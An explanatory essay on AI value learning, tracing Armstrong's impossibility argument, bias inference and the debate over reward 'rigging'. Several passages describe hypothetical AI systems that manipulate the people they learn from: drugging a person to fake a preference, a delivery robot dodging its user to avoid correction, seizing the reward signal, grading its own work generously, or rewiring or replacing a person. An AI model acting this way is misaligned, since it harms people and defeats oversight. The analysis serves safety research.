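David Lewis added desires to the problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. One of Lewis's constraints is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. This would exclude the Alice who wants Bob and always acts as if she wanted money. But it would allow an Alice whose only desire is to do exactly what she does, since she has a good reason for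 every action. To exclude her, Lewis needs his own principle of charity, which says roughly that Karl should believe and want what we would if we had lived his life.

Lewis was confident that the right constraints would leave no serious ambiguity. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed two perfect but really different interpretations of Karl, he would conclude that a constraint was still missing. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem is compatible with this view, because it concerns a learner without such constraints. But the view isn't much use to an engineer who needs the missing constraint before switching the machine on. The principle of charity is also least reliable for people whose lives and tastes differ greatly from the interpreter's, and they are the easiest people to misread.

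### Two programs that make the same call

Lewis allowed the interpreter to know what is inside Karl's head, and Armstrong wants a value learner to use this kind of information too. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he argues that neither people's choices nor their statements reliably reveal their preferences. In his view, a person prefers at a given moment whatever they label as better in their internal model of the situation. When people knowingly lie, what they say differs from that model.

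These models usually cover very little. Someone deciding whether to invite a friend to the cinema thinks about the film, themselves and the friend, and almost nothing else. Armstrong calls the result a partial preference. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* describes even smaller fragments, such as the passing thought that someone is being silly, and lists three ways to identify them. A learner could examine the internal model directly, look for regret and surprise, or trust certain statements that people make in certain circumstances.

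Regret and trusted statements are forms of behaviour, so somebody first has to decide what regret looks like and when people tell the truth. Armstrong would believe a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer over an insecurely employed worker speaking on stage to the whole office. Most of us would agree, but we would be relying on our own understanding of people.

Direct access is different because it can distinguish between two agents that always act alike. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong illustrates this with a short poker program:

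P = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂

If P is above 0.5, call; otherwise, fold.

Here h₁ is Alice's chance of winning if Bob's cards are random, h₂ is her chance judging by his behaviour, and a sets the weight she gives to h₁. With the earlier figures, h₁ is 0.99 and h₂ is 0.10, so a program that uses only the cards (a = 1) calls, and one that uses only Bob's behaviour (a = 0) folds. If we change "above" to "below", each program does the opposite.

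So two programs call. The one with "above" and a = 1 appears to be trying to win with a hand it rates as the better one. The one with "below" and a = 0 appears to be trying to lose with a hand it rates as the worse one. An observer at the table would see the same call from both, but anyone who read the code would attribute opposite aims to them.

This reading depends on what h₁ and h₂ mean, and Armstrong warns readers to be suspicious of the helpful names he has given these variables. h₁ has a fairly clear meaning because it rises with the strength of Alice's hand. But h₂ is only a number that changes with how confident Bob looks. If Alice thinks he is a bluffer, his confidence suggests that his cards are poor. A program with "above" and a = 0 would still fold, but with a hand that it rated as likely to win.

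Armstrong therefore looks for signs of what a component is for. If h₂ moves in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, it is more plausibly an estimate of who will win. That interpretation would be more plausible still if h₂ also rose when Alice's own cards were better.

It can be less clear that Alice is trying to understand Bob. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives the clue "aquatic" to make Alice choose "dolphin", but her model of his associations puts "New York" closer to the clue because it is a coastal city. Her program also updates this model in the wrong direction, so it gets worse with every round. Viewed on its own, this component could just as well have been designed to make her lose. Armstrong would still say that she is trying to understand Bob if the component belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him.

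Reading the code therefore gives the learner more evidence, but the learner still has to interpret it. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* reports a later argument that even an agent's full algorithm isn't enough to deduce its reward function or its degree of rationality.

### Are momentary preferences any easier to find?

The strongest criticism of Armstrong's plan came from the comments under *Figuring out what Alice wants*. He had proposed to start from proto-preferences, the judgements people make in the moment, and to combine them in a way that respects what people want their preferences to be. A reader objected that neither proto-preferences nor the methods people use to infer them are any easier to identify than preferences, and that Armstrong's own impossibility result applies unchanged to momentary preferences.

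Armstrong conceded that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting their proto-preferences, but he thought both could be done. He defined a proto-preference as a partial model that a person builds of a real or imagined situation, together with a label that marks some of the actions or outcomes in it as better than others. A learner that examines these models has information beyond behaviour, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Armstrong acknowledged that treating the labels as the person's actual preferences requires a further normative assumption.

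The reader found this specific enough to be useful but still saw a gap. When you imagine what Alice wants, your brain contains a model of her, including her labels for good and bad. An AI learning your values has to know that those labels aren't yours. It also has to decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong answered that they don't, although a person's attitude to their own reflexes does.

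Another concern was that an AI working with your models would inherit your mistakes, so if you misunderstand engineering, it might too. Armstrong replied with the example of believing that you should help a drowning person if it is easy to do so. An AI that understood what these words refer to could carry out the rescue with technology you had never imagined. He expected the preference to be strong in central cases like this one and weaker where its categories become vague.

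The reader predicted that most neuroscientists would say they couldn't find such models now or within ten years. Armstrong was sure that neuroscience could establish, for example, whether people are truthful when they call anchoring a bias, but he admitted that his broader claims for it were closer to science fiction for now. The reader still said they were more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other.

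The reply answers the charge that the theorem applies word for word, because the theorem is about policies and Armstrong also uses what happens inside the person's head. But the wider objection remains, since any rule for choosing which labels count is an assumption of the same kind as the ones he hoped to extract. Even correctly extracted labels might not cover a given case. In the interview, he says that preferences are contradictory, changeable and manipulable, but that the hardest problem is that they are underdefined. When an elected leader begins to act like a tyrant, people may have no settled view about whether to resist or wait for the next election, because they have never considered that exact situation.

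### Learning how people go wrong

Another reader suggested treating the proposal as an attempt to learn a model of human mistakes from how people interpret one another. Paul Christiano had explained why a value learner needs such a model in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In his easy version of the problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find some reasonable representation of a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open.

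The usual strategy is to explain behaviour as the pursuit of a goal plus some mistakes. An AI can do better than the person only if it knows which actions were mistakes, and predicting behaviour accurately isn't enough to identify them. If Alice misreads her cards whenever she is tired, the AI can improve its predictions by taking her tiredness into account. But those predictions will be the same whether it treats her bad plays as errors or as a taste for losing when tired.

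Shah, introducing Armstrong's argument, notes that a learner needs further assumptions to infer a person's biases and reward together. Researchers have tried different ways of supplying these assumptions.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman wrote the biases into their models by hand. The models allow for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward d minutes away might count for only 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Suppose a man values a salad at 15 and a doughnut at 6. The salad bar is five minutes away, and he passes a doughnut shop three minutes into the walk. Another doughnut shop is two minutes away in the other direction. When he sets out, the salad is worth 15/6 = 2.5 to him and a doughnut from the nearer shop is worth 6/3 = 2, so he heads for the salad. When he reaches the doughnut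 shop on the way, the doughnut is worth 6 and the salad, still two minutes away, is worth 15/3 = 5, so he goes in.

A learner that assumed perfect planning would have trouble explaining this behaviour. Someone who wanted a doughnut should have gone to the nearer shop, and someone who wanted salad shouldn't have stopped. Temptation explains both the route and the doughnut. Evans and colleagues also asked people to infer preferences from the same choices they gave their model. Like the model, people explained some choices as systematic departures from the best plan.

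If the man knows his own weakness, he may take a six-minute route that avoids the shop. A learner that knows how he discounts can use this detour to narrow down how much he values the salad. He would take the detour only if he would otherwise have given in, so the salad must be worth less than 18. It must also be worth more than 14, or he would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop. A perfectly patient man who walked straight to the salad bar would reveal only that he valued the salad at more than 6. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found the same effect more generally in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021). An irrational person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one if the learner has the right model of their irrationality, but inference with the wrong model can be worse than no inference at all.

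Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They simulated people in small grid worlds, gave them biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and trained a neural network to reproduce how they planned. The method still assumed that each person planned the same way in every task. It also needed either some tasks where the reward was known or an initial planner that was close to optimal.

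Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates planning, and replacing an exact planner with a network lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The researchers recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in what psychologists already know. The loss in accuracy may shrink as networks improve, but the assumptions would still be necessary.

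### Whether language models have picked up the assumptions

Novels, advice columns and court reports explain people's behaviour by describing what they wanted and where they went wrong. A language model trained on such text could learn a concept of wanting without anybody defining it, though the concept would be as vague as ours in borderline cases. This wouldn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the explanations in the text would supply the normative assumptions.

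Language models appear to have learned assumptions similar to the ones people use to read one another. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) compared several models' inferences from other people's decisions with those of human participants, and found that the two were highly correlated. But when the models predicted what people would choose, they overestimated how rational people are. Their predictions were closer to expected value theory, which says that people choose the option with the highest average payoff, than to people's actual choices.

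An even chance of winning £80 is worth £40 on average. Someone who assumes that people maximise their average winnings will expect them to prefer this gamble to a certain £30, but many people would take the £30. Before deciding whether to talk them out of that choice, an adviser has to answer the normative question of whether they are making a mistake or simply value certainty.

Liu and colleagues note that people also tend to overestimate how rational others are, so the models seem to have learned how people read one another, including the errors. This is encouraging for Armstrong's proposal, because it suggests that a machine can acquire the shared assumptions without anyone writing them down. It also supports the reader who objected that an AI shouldn't act on a judgement about someone's values just because people would currently make that judgement. Much more capable models have since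 replaced those the study tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so the size of the error may be out of date.

Training on records of what people do can correct the predictions. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) trained an existing language model further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did. Centaur could therefore be much better than its predecessors at anticipating that someone will take the £30. But its training rewards it for predicting the choice, whether or not the choice was a mistake, so an adviser that relied on it would still need another way to decide whether the person would be better off with the gamble.

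## A human given heroin: an AI that produces the evidence it wants

An AI that predicts people's choices well can also predict what they would choose after it had done something to them. Suppose Leo has never taken heroin and would turn it down. If somebody injected him with it against his will, he would ask for more. An AI that treats requests as evidence of preferences could therefore obtain evidence that Leo likes heroin by injecting him with it.

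In his 2016 post, Armstrong argued that the assistance game (CIRL) gives an AI a reason to manipulate the evidence it learns from, because its score depends on the reward function it learns. If it assumes that the human is perfectly rational, and can predict and manipulate what the human does, it can make the human confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. Armstrong thought that a wider range of models wouldn't help, because the AI would manipulate its choice between them in the same way. He gave the example of an alief, an automatic attitude that resembles a belief. Someone on a glass balcony may know that it will hold and still feel that they are about to fall. An AI trying to understand people could use this concept to model them better, but an AI that stood to gain from a particular answer could use it to blur the line between what a person wants and what is only a bias.

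Paul Christiano and another researcher, Jessica Taylor, replied in the comments. They doubted that anybody would build an AI that behaved like this.

### A robot that avoids its user

Christiano had already described a related fault in a post on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. A robot has to deliver an item to its user, say Leo, and estimates a 60 per cent chance that he wants it at home and a 40 per cent chance that he wants it at the office. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. The robot always acts on the reward function that best explains what it has seen so far, so it sets off for his home.

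One route passes the restaurant where Leo is having lunch. If he wants the item at the office, he will say so, and the robot will change its reward function and go there instead, which would be a failure by its present reward function. Passing the restaurant is therefore worth 0.6 on average, compared with 1 for avoiding it, so the robot would accept a detour that reduced its reward by up to 0.4 to keep out of Leo's sight.

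Christiano suggested two repairs. The robot could learn preferences about its own conduct, since Leo would obviously object to a robot that hid from him. Or its designers could give it the permanent goal of satisfying whatever Leo wants, and let it treat what he wants as an ordinary unknown fact. Delivering without asking would then be worth 0.6 and asking first would be worth 1, so the robot would seek him out. Christiano thought both repairs were workable and that the fault wasn't a serious obstacle to value learning.

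Armstrong replied that the permanent goal still has to include a definition of what Leo wants. If the designers define it as whatever Leo says when asked, and the trip to the office uses more energy, the robot has a reason to force him to say "home". Christiano considered this a very odd definition. He thought it more natural to model Leo's words as an effect of preferences he already has. A robot with that model would learn nothing about his preferences by forcing him to speak.

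### One model or two

Taylor made the same point with numbers. In CIRL, she said, the person's utility function is a historical fact that the AI can discover but can't change. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Leo likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to him if he likes it and −5 if he doesn't, and going without is worth 0. The AI either gives him heroin or doesn't. In both cases he then says whether he likes it, and the AI expects him to be right 80 per cent of the time.

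Giving him heroin is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 on average, so the AI doesn't give it. It could also work this out from the two things Leo might say afterwards:

| Leo's report after heroin | Chance of this report | Chance that he likes heroin, given the report | Average value of having given it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I like it" | 44% | 73% | 2.3 |
| "I don't like it" | 56% | 14% | −3.6 |

If the AI weights the last column by the chance of each report, it gets −1 again. Weighted the same way, 73 per cent and 14 per cent average to the 40 per cent it started with. This is called conservation of expected evidence. Someone who reasons consistently may expect to learn something, but can't expect to end up more convinced of a particular conclusion on average. If they did expect that, they should already be more convinced of it.

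Taylor then reconstructed the design that she thought Armstrong must have in mind. It has one model, P, for predicting what Leo will say, and another, Q, for inferring what he wants from it. The AI scores each of its actions a as follows:

score(a) = Σ P(report | a) × Σ Q(U | report, a) × U(a)

The first sum runs over Leo's possible reports and the second over his possible utility functions U. Q is the model in the table. P is more accurate, and correctly predicts that Leo will say "I like it" once he has had heroin. The AI therefore expects a report that would raise its estimate from 40 to 73 per cent and make heroin worth about 2.3. Withholding heroin is worth 0, so the AI gives it to him. It would do so whenever the chance of that report under P was above about 61 per cent.

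The AI expects to become more convinced that Leo likes heroin, which violates conservation of expected evidence. Taylor called the design weird and inconsistent with the research on inverse reinforcement learning, and said she knew of no one who had recommended it.

Christiano argued that a learner with a single model couldn't behave this way, even if the model was badly wrong. Suppose the designers assume that people always report their preferences correctly. The AI will believe Leo when he asks for heroin, but only because its model leaves out the injection's effect on what he says. It therefore has no reason to inject him to change his answer. If the model included that effect, the AI would discount the answer.

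He allowed for two exceptions. The designers might tell the AI directly how to update on what people say, without modelling why they say it, or they might write a model in which the AI's actions help determine the person's preferences. He didn't expect anyone to do either. He saw no advantage in using two models, because an AI that interprets people with a bad model will do badly however well it predicts them.

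Armstrong defended the second model by arguing that predicting behaviour doesn't reveal what people value. He gave the example of someone who is threatened with a gun and reports being maximally happy. A sensible interpretation is that the person is lying, but an AI that assumes people are rational will conclude that the person enjoys being threatened.

### A Leo who likes heroin only when someone forces it on him

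Taylor asked Armstrong whether he was worried that an AI would eventually replace a model that predicted badly. Armstrong replied that the AI doesn't need two conflicting models, because it can explain everything Leo does by attributing an odder preference to him. He worked this out in a follow-up post, *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*.

The AI can force heroin on Leo or leave him alone. He then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. The AI assumes that he is rational, meaning that his response always matches his utility function. It considers five simple utility functions, one for each response, and 20 compound ones. Under a compound function, he feels one way about heroin if the AI has forced it on him and another way if it hasn't.

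At first the AI assigns a probability of 0.45 to Leo strongly disliking heroin and 0.45 to him mildly disliking it. Forcing it on him is then worth less than 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15. Leaving him alone is worth more than 1.15, so the AI does that.

But before acting, the AI learns how people react to heroin. It now knows that Leo will strongly seek more if it forces him to take some, and will mildly avoid heroin if it doesn't. Only one of the 25 utility functions fits both facts, the one in which Leo strongly likes heroin when forced to take it and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. Under this utility function, forcing him is worth 2 and leaving him alone is worth 1, so the AI forces him.

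Christiano's argument doesn't exclude this AI. The AI has a single model, which includes the effect of the injection on Leo's behaviour, but it misreads that effect as part of what he has always wanted. It also behaved well until its predictions improved. In a better model, heroin would override Leo's wishes, so he would ask for more regardless of what he had wanted before, and his request wouldn't be evidence of those earlier wishes. But the AI can't discover that heroin overrides his wishes by watching him, because whatever he does, some compound utility function will fit it, just as every reward function had a compatible planner for H and its buttons.

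### How much is the injection worth?

The most serious objection in the comments on *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* concerns the figures 2 and 1. Leo responds only after the AI has decided whether to inject him, so his behaviour can't reveal how he compares being injected with being left alone. Suppose we subtract 3 from the value of everything that can happen to him after an injection. He would rank those outcomes as before and seek heroin just as strongly, but forcing him would now be worth −1, so the AI would leave him alone. Leo's behaviour fits both versions, and the AI's decision depends on which one its prior favours.

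Another reader illustrates the second version with a drug that does nothing except cure its own severe withdrawal symptoms. Nobody gains from the first dose, but anyone who has had it has an excellent reason to take a second. A perfectly rational person would behave exactly as Leo does and would be right to dread the first injection.

Armstrong agreed that the AI would need a common scale for the two situations. He had assumed that it would treat the strength of Leo's craving as a sign of how rewarding heroin was. His critic asked why a craving should show that having heroin is wonderful, when it could equally show that going without is terrible. Armstrong conceded that this was a good point. The heroin model therefore shows that a consistent learner with a wrong assumption may drug someone, but not that it will generally tend to do so.

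The critic also doubted Armstrong's claim that the AI made Leo's preferences easier to satisfy. If addicts wanted twice as much heroin as the AI could supply, their preferences would be harder to satisfy, but an AI that looked for strong cravings would still cause addiction. Armstrong saw heroin as only a first step. Once Leo was addicted, the AI could offer him another dose for agreeing that his true reward function was whatever the AI liked, and it would believe him if it still assumed he was rational.

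Ruling out compound utility functions altogether would also rule out ordinary preferences that have the same structure. One reader replaced the heroin with a single sock. Someone who has been handed one sock will look for another, and nobody would think that sinister. In the 2020 post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong points out that people want food when they are hungry and don't want it when they are full. An AI that couldn't represent this would misunderstand people's preferences about food.

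Leo would give the AI more information if he could influence whether the injection took place. A rational Leo would try to bring the injection about if he valued it and resist if he dreaded it. In an assistance game, he could also tell the AI beforehand not to give him heroin. Armstrong accepted that this makes CIRL slightly safer than learning from observation alone. But he thought it would make little difference with a very capable AI, which would already know when Leo would object and could look for similar situations that had never come up between them.

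### Bad inference without rigging

The dispute resumed in 2020 under Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*. Rohin Shah distinguished two ways of building the AI. In one, an estimator infers what the human wants by a fixed rule, and designers separately train an actor to score well on the estimator's output. Shah agreed that this actor would learn to mislead the estimator. This makes Taylor's two-model design less far-fetched than it seemed in 2016, because designers could arrive at it by training the two parts separately.

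In the other, the AI follows the best policy for an assistance game and judges every plan by its original beliefs about what the human wants. Such an AI might give Leo heroin to find out whether he liked it, misread his reaction and give him much more. But it wouldn't plan the first dose in order to convince itself that he likes heroin, because the rules of probability prevent it from expecting to become more convinced of that.

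Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that the estimator and the actor needn't be in conflict. Both could know how Leo reacts before and after an injection and conclude, without either deceiving the other, that he likes heroin when someone forces it on him. Armstrong added that a reasonable reward function can also produce behaviour that looks like rigging. If an operation would help Leo but the AI may perform it only with his consent, the AI would have a reason to talk him into it, and the designers would have to decide which methods of persuasion were acceptable.

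Shah answered that he had only been talking about rigging. He agreed that inferring rewards on the assumption that people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe", and that assistance games don't solve this. Armstrong acknowledged that he had misunderstood Shah. By the end, they agreed that the best policy for an assistance game doesn't rig its own learning, but can still treat Leo terribly if its assumptions about him are wrong.

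### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

The formal account of rigging comes from Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while also trying to maximise it. A learning process, written ρ, gives a probability to each reward function R after a complete history h, which is everything the agent has done and observed:

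P(R | h, ρ)

The definition is deliberately broad enough to cover both an agent that asks people what they want and one that writes down its own reward function and then reads it.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions don't change the average reward function it expects to end up with, and riggable otherwise. Unriggability is conservation of expected evidence applied to reward functions.

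Uninfluenceable learning meets a stronger condition. The reward function must depend only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but can't choose:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ

Here η is a rule that assigns a reward function to each environment, and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it is in.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward function, and being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward function.

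If the child knows that the parents agree but not what they think, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask. It then asks the mother, since that gives it a reward of 10.

In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the child's career, so the process isn't uninfluenceable.

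Rigging can make an agent act against every reward function it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 if it asks the father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under either reward function, with 10 points instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to accept one.

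They also prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds for the average reward function if the set of possible environments is large enough, but the facts that determine the reward may then be artificial. For example, if the parents answer independently, we can define the true reward as half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward when they disagree, and as one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward when both say "banker", with the two rewards swapped when both say "doctor". Few parents would mean this, but the averages are correct. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the two cases is exactly the banker reward. The same calculation gives the doctor reward if she says "doctor".

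### Four ways to ask a parent

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid based on this example. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and an agent that asks neither gives each reward function a weight of one half.

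They compared it with a counterfactual agent, whose reward function is whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. They treated her answer as the correct one.

| What the agent knows about the parents | Ordinary agent | Its own score | Its correct score | Counterfactual agent | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks mother, takes money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes money | 9.9 |
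| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks father | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks mother | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on an unknown answer | Asks father | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks father | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent knows what the mother will say but still walks over to ask her, because its reward function changes only when it hears her answer. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids asking, because until it hears the answer, the money is worth half of 10, minus the penalty for a step. Christiano's delivery robot avoided the restaurant for much the same reason.

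Even a rule that sounds careful can have this fault. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that must find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Its designers tell it to work out which guard is truthful and, once it is 99 per cent sure, to ask that guard and accept the answer. Suppose it is 98 per cent sure, expects the truthful guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide. It will stop investigating, or use the delay to force the guard to say "death". Asking a guard at random and believing the answer would be a proper learning process, although the answer would be a lie half the time.

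The counterfactual agent has no such incentive. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write in the envelope in an hour's time, it can write one itself. If we tell it to maximise the one that someone would have written had we never switched the agent on, writing one itself achieves nothing. For Leo, the equivalent is what he would have said if nobody had injected him. The AI would have to estimate that, and somebody would have to define "asking" and "Leo".

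### What the conditions let through

Conservation of expected evidence can't prevent every kind of manipulation. Armstrong mentions Taylor's example of an AI that forces a person to answer a question at random. The AI's expected belief stays the same, but the answer becomes meaningless.

In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it gets 1 for losing instead. The chance that its reward favours white is one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

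Even an uninfluenceable learning process can reward an AI for drugging people. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined an agent whose reward function always measures how much its teacher smiles. The agent can't change this reward function, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with something that causes smiling. The commenter concluded that the mathematical property doesn't guarantee what its name suggests, and that the model needs to represent the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

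Taylor's two-model AI is riggable, because it expects to finish 73 per cent sure that Leo likes heroin if it injects him but only 14 per cent sure if it leaves him alone. The second figure assumes that, if left alone, he would say he doesn't like it. The AI in Armstrong's heroin model is uninfluenceable, because it is already certain of Leo's compound utility function and nothing it does will change that belief.

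The same commenter warned that a learner that assumes nobody can influence a reward may have to believe strange things about an environment where somebody clearly can. In the heroin model, for example, the AI rules out in advance that an injection could change what Leo wants, so it has to conclude that he wanted to be injected.

### Which training methods meet the condition

A training method is uninfluenceable if people supply all the information about the reward before the AI acts, and the AI can't tamper with it. Inverse reinforcement learning from old recordings qualifies. So does reinforcement learning from human feedback, if developers collect the comparisons in advance, train a reward model on them once, and leave it unchanged while the AI trains. Training against a fixed program that checks answers to mathematics problems also qualifies, if the AI can't edit the program. All of these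 methods can still reward the wrong thing, as the smiling teacher example shows.

An AI can generally influence what it learns if people give it more feedback during training. Christiano and colleagues used this approach in 2017. It lets people correct a reward model when the AI finds a way to exploit it, but the AI's behaviour also affects which judgements people make, and so which reward function it learns. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certain to be riggable. They consider uninfluenceable learning desirable, but note that designers would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance.

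A training process that can be rigged doesn't necessarily produce an AI that rigs it. If each round of training rewards the AI only for its score under the current reward model, the AI isn't rewarded for influencing the next one. It has an incentive to do so when training also rewards earlier actions for what they lead people to say later. This could happen with an assistant that developers score over months of conversation with the same person.

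A large reward for satisfying people can mislead an AI even if it can't choose its reward function. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers an idealised agent that must infer from such rewards what satisfies people. It may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfies them. No observation can refute this, because the agent learns only from cases in which the reward arrives. The agent then has a reason to take control of the reward and send it to itself.

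The AI has the most direct influence when it grades its own work. Developers increasingly use self-evaluation to train models, as in Constitutional AI, where a model judges answers against written principles. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) sets out conditions under which a model always does better by controlling the reward signal than by focusing on its task. A model that marks its own answers can raise its score by marking more generously. A separate grader that stays fixed throughout training would remove that option, although the model could still learn to write answers that fool the grader.

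## A human replaced by something easier to satisfy

Ida wants ten things from life, all equally, and an AI that understands her perfectly can get her six of them but not the other four. For example, she wants to talk to her brother, but he refuses to speak to her, and she wants to sing in a choir but has no ear for music. If the AI's score is the share of her wants it satisfies, it gets 0.6.

The AI has also found a way to alter Ida's brain so that she wants only socks. It could then supply her with socks on 99 days in 100, which would score 0.99. If it replaced her with a rock and served the rock instead, it would score 1, because a constant reward is always at its maximum. The AI may be entirely right about what Ida wants now and what she would want after the change, but whether it leaves her alone depends on whose wants its designers told it to satisfy.

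### The person or the position

"Maximise what the human wants" might refer to what Ida wants now. The future with socks would fulfil only one of her ten wishes, to live to a great age, so she would give it 0.1. She would give the rock 0. The instruction might also refer to the wants of whoever is in her place later, just as an order to guard the president covers the next president too. Or it might mix the two:

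| | Ida's present wants | Wants of whoever is in her place later | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Ida as she is | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Make her want only socks | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.545 |
| Replace her with a rock | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An even mixture protects Ida, but not by much. If w is the weight on her present wants, leaving her alone scores 0.6, altering her brain scores 0.99 − 0.89w, and bringing in the rock scores 1 − w. The AI brings in the rock when w is below about 0.09, alters her brain when w is between about 0.09 and 0.44, and leaves her alone only when w is higher.

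It often makes sense for a robot to serve whoever is in Ida's place. When she moves out, her household robot should serve the next tenant, and a hospital robot should serve whoever is in the bed. But this becomes a problem when the robot can decide who takes that person's place.

These scores also depend on how the designers scale different people's wants. The forum post *optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men* describes a common failure in which an AI maximises whichever utility function u, from some large set, the human agrees to. The AI then has a reason to make the human agree to the u that is easiest to score highly on. Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant can change which u is easiest, even though it doesn't change the preferences the function describes. If Ida's ten wishes counted for 2 in total, leaving her alone would score 1.2 and beat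 both alternatives.

Suppose the designers instead scaled every utility function so that the best result the AI could achieve scored 1. The AI would then neither gain nor lose by replacing Ida, so a small saving on electricity could determine whether it did. The post suggests a test that doesn't require comparing people's scores. It calls a learning process honest if people's final values don't depend sensitively on what the AI valued at the start. An AI that turns Ida into a sock-lover because socks are cheap fails this test.

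### Finding Ida in the world

The AI has to work out which part of the world is Ida before it can serve her present wants. Armstrong warned in 2016 that an AI might settle on a model in which "the hypothalamus is the human, the rest of the brain is this complicated noise". The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst and body temperature. Under this model, Ida gets what she wants when she goes to the fridge, but her writing to her brother is a result of noise.

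Armstrong thought that such a model could fit behaviour very well, depending on how complicated the AI allows the noise to be. The noise accounts for behaviour that the supposed preferences don't explain, as an odd planner did in the earlier cases. An AI that believed the model would think that a feeding tube and a heated room served the person very well. It might switch off the rest of the brain to reduce the noise, and it wouldn't count this as replacing the person, because its definition of the person leaves out the rest of the brain.

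Armstrong also mentions a model of a person as a mixture of conflicting agents. If one part of Ida wants cake and another wants to lose weight, the AI could satisfy the first part much more easily. Strengthening that part at the expense of the other would look like helping her, but it would change her in much the same way as the operation.

### An agent at odds with its own definition

Some designs try to exclude replacement from the start. In the agent that Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes, the first stage learns a model of the world and the people in it without acting on it. The second stage chooses actions by asking the modelled people to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. Hibbard rejects the obvious method, which is to ask people in each future how satisfied they are, because the agent could raise their ratings by altering them. His agent asks a model of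 each person as they are now to explore the future in an interactive simulation and rate it from there. In simplified form,

score of a future = average, over everyone alive now, of the rating that their present values give to their life in that future

Today's Ida would walk through the sock-lover's house and rate it 0.1. The average covers only people alive now, so the agent also gains nothing by creating new people who are easier to please.

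Hibbard counts the dead as 0, because dropping them from the average could give the agent a reason to kill. Suppose Ida rates her future at 0.6 and her neighbour rates his at 0.8, for an average of 0.7. If Ida died, dropping her would raise the average to 0.8, while counting her as 0 would lower it to 0.4.

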